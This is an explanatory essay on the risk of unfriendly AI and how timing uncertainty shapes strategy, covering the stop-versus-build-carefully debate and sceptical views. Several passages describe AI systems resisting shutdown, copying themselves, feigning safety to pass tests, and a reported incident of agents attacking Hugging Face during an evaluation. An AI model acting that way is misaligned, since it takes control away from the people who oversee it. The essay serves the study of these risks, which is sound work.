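# Reducing the risk of unfriendly AI when its arrival cannot be predicted, and how those who work on it can cooperate

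## What unfriendly AI means and how the question of timing arose

Unfriendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with human survival or flourishing, whether or not anyone intended harm. The people who worry about it think such a system could kill everyone. They disagree, often sharply, about how likely that is, when someone could build one, and what to do before then. The vocabulary dates from around 2000, when the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "Friendly AI" for an advanced AI that pursues an idealised version of humane values. By the end of 2015, he was calling it an old term in *Friendly AI*. Researchers now mostly say "alignment", which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

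An AI can be unfriendly without any ill will. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, asked an audience of AI researchers to picture a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings; the system only has to pick the actions that make some outcome most likely. If its owner unplugs the robot, it can't play any more games, so preventing that serves its goal better than allowing it. The robot would also break into other machines and copy itself. People would get hurt because they were in the way of it playing more chess.

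The glossary entry in Alignment Forum's *Unfriendly artificial intelligence* includes a much stronger claim in its definition, that almost any powerful AI is lethal unless somebody has explicitly programmed it to be benevolent. This is a contested conclusion, and a reader can accept the concept of unfriendly AI while rejecting it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People define both terms differently, so a forecast is hard to interpret without its author's definition. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI powerful enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives examples of what would meet his threshold. AI would cross it if it could take over from humanity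 were it misaligned, had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or had doubled the global rate of technological progress. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which includes futures where people survive but never again have a say in what happens.

### The argument, step by step

The worry about unfriendly AI is older than computers, but today's researchers inherited their version of it from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with an argument for haste, declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Later writers, including Vernor Vinge in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), quote the passage in which Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual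 activity of any human. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Humans would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Those steps don't determine how fast AI would improve. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) noted that each improvement makes AI systems better at finding the next one, but that researchers find the easy improvements first. Progress accelerates if ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements, and otherwise tails off. They expected progress to be fast, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck,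 so whoever wrote the right program would already have plenty of hardware to run many copies of it. That assumption is out of date because, as Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes*, training a leading model now takes so much computing power that only companies can pay for it. Good's feedback loop may still work, but nobody can assume that spare hardware will be available.

Good's proviso about docility matters if great intelligence can exist without good values, and Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it can. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting grains of sand or calculating the decimals of pi forever. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He gives several replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent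 mind would discover moral truths and act on them. One is David Hume's view that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, a system might have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who could be a brilliant planner even if he is irrational.

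This claim is only about which minds are possible, and it leaves open how often real developers would end up with a bad one. Bostrom adds that a goal like counting sand is probably easier to build in than humane values, but he gives little argument for this, and much of the later dispute about how likely unfriendly AI is depends on whether he is right.

Some subgoals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, even if their final goals are very different. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals from changing, greater intelligence, better technology, and the acquisition of resources. An AI's pursuit of resources could conflict with human needs, because people need energy, matter and land to live, and the AI could have other uses for all of them.

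A little arithmetic shows how the chess robot gets from its goal to its conduct. Omohundro assumes that a capable system chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is a number for how well the outcome serves the goal. Let each game of chess count one point. Suppose, with invented figures, that submitting to the off switch means no more games, while an attempt to block it has one chance in ten of securing a thousand. Submitting scores 0 and resisting scores 100. A cleverer robot has better odds, so its score for resisting is higher still. The remedy has to lie in U, which the designer must write so that resisting loses points, and writing it well is a large part of the alignment problem.

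Omohundro expects real systems to fit the formula because anything else wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles for ever. A system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws, until it behaved like the rational agent of economics textbooks. Bostrom accepts less than this, because an agent that never meets a cunning bookmaker loses little through a few incoherent beliefs, and removing them takes effort. An agent might even change its own final goals, for instance to make a promise credible. Gathering resources may not benefit an agent with poor technology or powerful rivals, and Bostrom's strongest claims about resources concern a single superintelligence with no serious competition.

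Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complains that very smart people still dispute logic that his nine-year-old nephew can follow. The logic is valid, but one can reasonably dispute whether the systems developers build will meet its premises. An ordinary chess program, for example, has no model of its own power supply.

If the premises do hold, they make timing harder to handle. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, because humans who realised it was unsafe would destroy it and stop it from achieving its goal. Good behaviour in weak systems would then be poor evidence of how strong ones would behave, and nobody could count on a clear warning before the dangerous system arrived.

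### From building friendly AI to reducing a risk

Good had thought his machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. By 1970 he was making a different argument. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser under his forum name (lukeprog, 2012), quotes him as saying that even if the chance of early arrival was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider the possibility. Good wanted somebody to found an association for the purpose, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He was already addressing the question of timing that people argue about now, and he thought there was reason to start without knowing the date.

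Thirty years later, in July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded an organisation of roughly that kind, the Singularity Institute, but with a different purpose. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its stated mission in tax filings up to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute dropped that wording in 2007, and over the following years its aim became reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky's own views changed more. Justen quotes him declaring, around 1998, that his provisional definition of the good was reaching the Singularity, the leap to superhuman intelligence, as fast as possible. Someone who believes that would welcome an early date, which leaves less time to prepare for anyone who fears the result.

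The institute changed course less than its new mission suggests. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues still named Friendly AI as the institute's primary approach. But they wrote that they did not know when the intelligence explosion would occur, asked for safety plans that allowed for AI arriving in the medium term, and recommended starting with work whose benefits would compound. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky now wants AI development to stop, which divides him from many of his former allies.

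The early circle was tiny, and it helped start the companies whose work some of its members came to fear. Justen traces it to the Extropians, an email list of technological optimists where Yudkowsky became a prominent voice in the mid-1990s. Bostrom and Shane Legg were also on the list. At a party in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who within weeks made the first major investment in their company, DeepMind. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly so that Hassabis would not control AGI alone. Senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders on safety.

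Institutes and money arrived more slowly. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a sharp critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. In 2016 his organisation made risks from advanced AI an official focus, and it has since directed more than $530 million to the cause. (It is now called Coefficient Giving, and Justen discloses that it funds his employer.) The subject became public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes the same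 year.

The AI-risk community, the people who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, now includes safety teams inside AI laboratories, campaigners who want those laboratories closed, and researchers, funders and officials.

### Three questions, and how to read a timeline

People in this community and their critics often confuse three questions: how likely a catastrophe is, when the AI in question will arrive, and how much work can change the outcome. Answering one does not settle the others. Suppose Ann expects AGI in 2030 and puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, while Ben expects it in 2070 and puts the chance at 40%. Ann is much less worried, though she expects AGI sooner. Carla may agree with both of Ben's estimates and still think research today is a waste, because the systems of 2070 will look nothing like ours. People who say "It is decades away, so the risk is small" are inferring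 a probability from a date, and those who say "We are doomed, so why bother" are assuming that the probability cannot change. To value a piece of work, one needs three estimates for each possible year of arrival: the probability that AI arrives then, the probability of catastrophe if it does, and the share of that danger the work would remove.

A timeline here means a person's probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI will arrive. It can be drawn as a curve over the coming years, where the area under any stretch is the probability of arrival in that period. The mode is the year at the curve's highest point, and the median is the year by which arrival is 50% likely. The 80% interval runs from the year by which arrival is 10% likely to the year by which it is 90% likely.

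Ord examines the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI soon. The forecast is a probability curve for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The mode comes before the median because AI cannot arrive in the past but could take a very long time, which gives the curve a long thin tail to the right. Most listeners who hear "2030" will understand something like 2029 to 2031, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo means.

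Ord also divides the same curve by American presidential term, which gives 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If the present term ends without such a system, the remaining shares must be scaled up to total 100%, so the next term's share rises from 35% to 35/72, or about 49%. The forecaster would lose a little credibility relative to anyone who had put more weight on later dates, but the forecast would not have failed. Ord's own curve, for transformative AI, is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. On such a curve, AI could transform the world within a few years but will more likely take longer. People who each repeat only one of those claims can think they disagree, although the two are compatible.

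In late 2026, people disagree about whether current AI systems count as AGI. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can see plainly from the valley but whose edge is hard to find once they reach the haze. A piece in *Nature* in February argued that current systems already qualify; Ord sets the bar a little higher but grants that the matter is debatable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. It also lists two regularly updated measures of what AI systems can do: Epoch's Capabilities Index and the time horizon estimates of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the system completes at a stated success rate. Neither measure shows directly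 how close these systems are to doubling the rate of technological progress or to being able to take over.

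## Whether to stop building it or to build it carefully

Nobody can say how close today's AI systems are to being able to take over, and people who take the danger seriously have drawn opposite conclusions from that. Some want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Others want careful developers to keep building, but more slowly and with better safeguards. Both groups think racing ahead is reckless and want more alignment research, but they disagree about what that research can achieve while AI systems keep getting stronger.

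### The case for stopping

The best-known argument for stopping comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, quotes the book as limiting the claim in its title to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The conclusion could be false if developers used a different method or understood much better how these systems work.

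Their first premise is that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them. A programmer who writes a tax calculator can point to the line that works out the tax. A company training a language model instead starts with billions of arbitrary numbers. It has the model attempt a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and then nudges each number in whichever direction would have improved the answer. It repeats this process, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. The resulting model works, but nobody chose how it works. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the book's online supplement, describes the result as a mostly working answer that a simple optimiser stumbled on by trial and error. On this view, engineers have much less power to shape what a system does when they don't understand it.

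Even if the description is correct, the conclusion drawn from it may not follow, because people can sometimes control a result without understanding the mechanism. Farmers bred docile cattle for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a farmer could always slaughter a dangerous bull and breed from a calmer one, and the rest of the argument is about why developers of superintelligence could not do the same.

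The second premise is that an AI's goals will differ from the ones its developers intended. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 4*, a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", includes a question about how gradient descent compares with natural selection. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and it produced people who enjoy sex and sweet food. Those tastes served reproduction well enough until people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire drives that produce helpful behaviour in training but quite different behaviour once it has more options. Further training can't easily fix this, because it rewards good behaviour, which an unsafe AI can imitate.

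This analogy gives a reason to expect some mismatch, but not a lethal one. Natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can watch for bad behaviour, change the training data and start again. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks the companies' precautions are woefully inadequate, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice. But Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about much stronger systems.

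They think humans would lose any conflict with a superintelligence that had the wrong goals. Many critics find this step the easiest to accept. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, grants that a superintelligent AI with long-term goals and no particular wish for human happiness would mean "game over". The reviewer complains that the book should have done much more to spell out and defend its later assumptions.

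The third premise is that nobody can correct the first failure of a sufficiently capable system. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal." Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build the next one better, but if a superintelligence escapes control, no engineers will be left to learn from the failure. Methods that developers have tested on weaker systems must therefore work the first time on a stronger one, despite the crucial difference that the weaker systems could not have overpowered people.

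The choice between stopping and building carefully depends largely on how sharp the line is between failures people survive and failures they don't. If AI systems become more dangerous by small steps, developers may see many serious accidents before a fatal one, and learn from each. If capability jumps, or if a dangerous system hides what it can do, they may get no useful warning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little usable warning and do not think the field is ready. Their chapter on the companies' alignment plans is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*). MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

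### The treaty, and how long it would last

If these premises are right, a country cannot protect itself by giving up AI, because a superintelligence built elsewhere would kill its citizens too. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book, defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Countries that sign may not build one or do work that materially advances towards one. The drafters want the ban to start well short of superintelligence because nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

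The draft would control AI mainly by controlling chips, which inspectors can find more easily than software. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a site monitored by a new international agency. The agency could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

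These limits would undo years of progress. MIRI's *Summary* of its November 2025 agreement, which keeps the same thresholds, notes that GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that about 30 models had done so by 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so the treaty's ceiling is less than a tenth of the compute a leading model needed then. A low ceiling would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms and chips let developers train a dangerous system with less hardware. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into more efficient chips and into training methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable.

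The 2025 agreement begins with the United States and China, each with a veto, and other countries join later. Members could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military attacks on the facility. MIRI accepts this serious drawback because it thinks that, without an agreed way to verify what rivals were doing, states that understood the danger might attack one another anyway. MIRI also concedes that governments won't adopt the agreement without preparation, and it sketches a series of smaller agreements that could lead up to it. But Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking smaller steps first, because they doubt that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

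Most of the evidence suggests that the book's draft treaty is meant to delay superintelligence, though it has no end date and readers can easily take it for a permanent ban. MIRI's agreement would postpone superintelligence until developers have proper safeguards. MIRI says this could take decades, and it wants researchers to spend the time working out how to design superhuman minds safely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

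The difference between "not until shown safe" and "never" depends on what counts as showing safety. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 12* discusses the objection that nobody will ever prove a superintelligence safe, so people must accept some risk. If the standard is proof, the ban is permanent in practice. Requiring only a low probability of catastrophe means somebody has to estimate that probability, and supporters of the ban think the science for doing so does not exist yet.

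Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that lets companies continue until AI safety institutes find the risks unacceptable, at which point they must pause. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop, the reverse of MIRI's rule. With excellent evidence, the two rules would give nearly the same result. With poor evidence, development would continue under the treaty but stop under MIRI's rule. Anyone who expects the evidence to stay poor until very late has a strong reason to prefer MIRI's rule.

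### The case for building carefully

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that the treaty would stop. He agrees that developers could lose control of AI, and in September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wants time for safety research to catch up, but he does not want companies to stop training models.

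Amodei's case against stopping starts from the belief that somebody will build the technology anyway. If a careful company gives up, less careful rivals still have the chips, money and customers to build the dangerous system a little later. He worries most about authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

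This is a good argument against quitting alone, and supporters of a treaty accept it, which is why they want a treaty. It doesn't apply to a halt that binds everyone. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country gains from building an AI that could wipe out humanity. In that case states face a problem of trust and verification, and they have solved such problems before. To answer this, Amodei must also claim that a general halt is impossible or unwise. He claims both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

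The early political response gives some support to the claim that stopping is "infeasible". Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump and the Chinese leadership each rejected even the slowdown Amodei proposed in September. But Amodei's own plan ends in coordination with China, so their refusal counts against his plan as well. The claim that stopping is "undesirable" is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, he and MIRI disagree mostly about politics; otherwise, they disagree about AI itself.

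Amodei also holds that people learn to make AI safe by working on real systems. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two now, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, the value of a year's delay depends on when it comes, because a delay does very little for safety if researchers have nothing relevant to study.

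Bostrom, a philosopher who works outside the AI companies, makes the same argument in more general terms. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can only study its precursors and develop methods they hope will carry over. Once it exists, they can probe the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, after which the easy problems run out. These durations are assumptions in his model, and he cannot yet check them.

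They lead Bostrom to advice that differs from Amodei's. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI fairly quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it. Amodei wants to slow the approach to AGI as well, because he fears that AI systems that improve their successors could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control them. Nobody could then count on a calm period for studying them before deployment.

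Yudkowsky's third premise directly challenges both men, because a system strong enough to be worth studying may also be strong enough to deceive the people who study it. Amodei saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning developers can learn from, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's premise can reply that those agents were too weak to win, so fixing their faults proves little about agents that could. Amodei himself worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. By that estimate, developers have little time left to learn from small accidents.

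Finally, Amodei argues that cautious developers make the others more careful. In his view, the chance of disaster is not fixed and depends on how people build AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that its rivals can copy, and it competes for staff partly on its safety practices. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

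The evidence for this strategy is mostly Amodei's own account, and he runs a business that depends on its being true. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Mowshowitz thinks its effects are usually good. He objects that a company racing to build superintelligence encourages others to race too, and that the "top" they are all heading for is not nearly safe enough. Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the whole field. He says the strategy also works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the argument for being at the front. To know whether Anthropic has reduced the total risk, one would have to weigh the safer practices it has spread against the time everyone has lost because it sped up the field, and the stories about recruits are evidence only about the practices.

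Amodei's September plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries coordinate standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he added principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes safe development is possible now, or of how he would discover he was wrong. Unless Amodei states what result would change his mind, outsiders cannot tell how far to rely on the promise.

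### The deaths that delay would not prevent

Most of the debate leaves out the people who would die during a halt that lasts for decades. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may turn up if the patient waits, but the patient may die first.

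In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching now rather than never raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Most of the work is done by the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the left side would become (1 − *x*) × 60, and the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

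Real decision-makers can also wait, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long they should. In a rough version of his calculation, the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die of other causes, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better at first, but the gain shrinks as the risk falls. After nine years the risk is about 19%, and waiting another year would lose more lives than it saved.

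The best wait depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is about four years. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, the first year of waiting gains half a point and loses 1.25, so it is better to launch at once. In Bostrom's own tables, too, the longest waits come when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for, and most are shorter than ten years. In his model, it is best never to launch if the starting risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it.

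He then adds considerations that favor a longer or shorter wait. People who care less about the distant future, or who would refuse to bet their present life on a coin toss to double it, should wait longer. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. Better medicine would make waiting less harmful. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years would do less harm than waiting ten does now.

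One of the model's simplifications favours haste. In the model, 2.5% of people die every year, because a constant death rate must be that high to give an average of 40 more years of life. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the people alive. Actual death rates start low and rise with age, so the model exaggerates how many people would die in the first few years of delay, which are the years a pause would take up. At a death rate of 0.8%, the nine-year wait in the example becomes nineteen years. The right answer for that example is somewhere between the two, because today's population will grow older during the wait.

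Another weakness is the assumption that tests reveal how dangerous a system is. In a more elaborate version of the model, researchers test the finished system repeatedly, and a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. A good policy is then to launch early after a run of passes and delay after failures. But a system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them could pass every one, however dangerous it was. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the systems that matter to do this.

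A more basic objection is that the paper sets future generations aside, as Bostrom acknowledges. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the alternative for later work. Extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have come afterwards, and if those lives matter, even a small reduction in risk can justify a long delay. Bostrom points out that he reached this conclusion in 2003.

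Critics of the paper add that living people want humanity to outlast them. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life, nobody would lose a year, so Bostrom's method would register no harm, yet most people would call it a disaster. In his defense, philosophers often work out what a view implies without adopting it, and some people do justify rapid AI development by the lives it might save. Even so, humanity as a whole should not accept his 97% risk. His paper does show that a ban lasting decades could deprive many living people of their only chance of a much longer life, and supporters of such a ban should say why they think it is worth that loss.

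### Backing both strategies

Someone who finds neither case conclusive can support both. Suppose a funder with $40 million is 80% sure that careful building is the right strategy and 20% sure that a halt is. The first $10 million given to the right strategy removes one percentage point of risk, and each further $10 million removes half as much as the one before. The four instalments for careful building are then worth 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 points in expectation. The first instalment for a halt is worth 0.2, more than the fourth for careful building. The best split is therefore $30 million for careful building and $10 million for a halt, even though the funder thinks a halt is probably the wrong strategy. The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the first money given to a strategy does more good than later money.

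Some projects are useful under either strategy. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* recommends that governments promptly build an "off-switch", meaning the practical ability to halt AI development if they ever decide to. Governments would find out who is developing advanced AI, keep track of the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of secure sites and settle in advance who can order a stop. MIRI hopes the proposal will attract people who would not support a full ban, and it has attracted at least one. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, strongly supports the off-switch and preparations for a halt, but places most of its hope in strategies that do not need one, because a halt would be expensive and risky.

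The calculation is harder when one strategy interferes with the other. Money that helps a careful company compete may also speed up the race, and a campaign that treats the companies as reckless may make it harder for safety researchers to influence them. The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar dispute over tone in *Book Review*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares. People who favour gradual measures think moderation keeps them on good terms with industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might respond to a blunt warning. A funder who backs both needs some idea of whether the two messages weaken each other.

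### Where the two strategies part

Values account for some of the disagreement, especially the weight that people give to future generations. The rest turns on questions of fact:

- Do alignment methods that work on weaker systems still work on systems that could defeat their developers?
- Will developers see serious but survivable failures before a fatal one, and will they understand them in time?
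- Could the United States and China verify a halt, even as better algorithms reduce the hardware that a dangerous system needs?
- Does a careful company at the front make its rivals safer by more than it speeds them up?
- How much does each year of delay reduce the risk, and does a year gain more before AGI exists or just after?

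## The case that the risk is small or far off

Many informed people think Yudkowsky, Amodei and Bostrom are wrong to take seriously the possibility that AI kills everyone, though few of these skeptics think AI is harmless. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries much more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people than about AI wiping out the species.

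Sceptics also differ in degree. Some put the chance of catastrophe so close to zero that it should not affect anyone's decisions. Others think MIRI's 90% is absurd and put the chance at about 1%, but still consider a risk of 1% far too high. An argument strong enough to lower someone's estimate from 50% to 1% can be far too weak to lower it to one in a million.

### Slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can stay in control of it. The word does not mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

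They divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then learn to use the products, which may require new habits, workflows or laws. Each stage can only go so fast, so faster research does not remove the later delays. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before they gained much. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

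Change is slower still where mistakes do serious harm. A program can teach itself chess in a few hours because losing a game is harmless, whereas developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trial and improvement. The American company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep organisations cautious about giving AI important decisions, so that a robot that stole paperclips when sent to buy them would not be put in charge of a factory.

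They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that capability must bring power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A highly capable system without money, laboratories or weapons can do little, and people decide what access it gets. Engineers already know how to give a program only the permissions it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and cut it off when it crosses a threshold. Researchers call this approach control. Unlike alignment, it is supposed to work even if the system has the wrong goals.

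Extinction looks especially hard to bring about on this view. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and that defenders can intervene at each step. An AI trying to kill everyone would have to overcome such obstacles and then find the survivors in remote places. But an AI could take permanent control of the future without killing everyone, and that would be an existential catastrophe too.

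The follow-up also concedes that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can start using a new model immediately, even if a hospital may need ten years to trust it. An AI acting on its own would not have to wait either. Slow adoption is therefore much better evidence about AI's effect on jobs than about the risk of catastrophe, so the case for a small risk has to rest on people's ability to control AI and on the strength of society's defences.

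In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. This tested the case that the risk is small or far off, since Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

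Kapoor and Narayanan still think their main claims have held up, because the agents were caught misbehaving while they were far from able to do serious harm, they hid their traces badly, and the public reacted fiercely. They add that known control methods would have prevented the attack, though they expect such methods to keep up with stronger agents only if companies invest in them. This is reassuring about the engineering, but one of the world's leading AI companies had those methods available and did not use them adequately, which is a worrying sign about institutions. We also can't infer much from the agents' clumsiness, because clumsy agents are easier to catch.

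The main published reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Its author, Scott Alexander, strongly emphasizes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that the bottlenecks are outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. For example, a new drug still has to go through trials, no matter how capable its inventor is. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

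### Tools that developers correct

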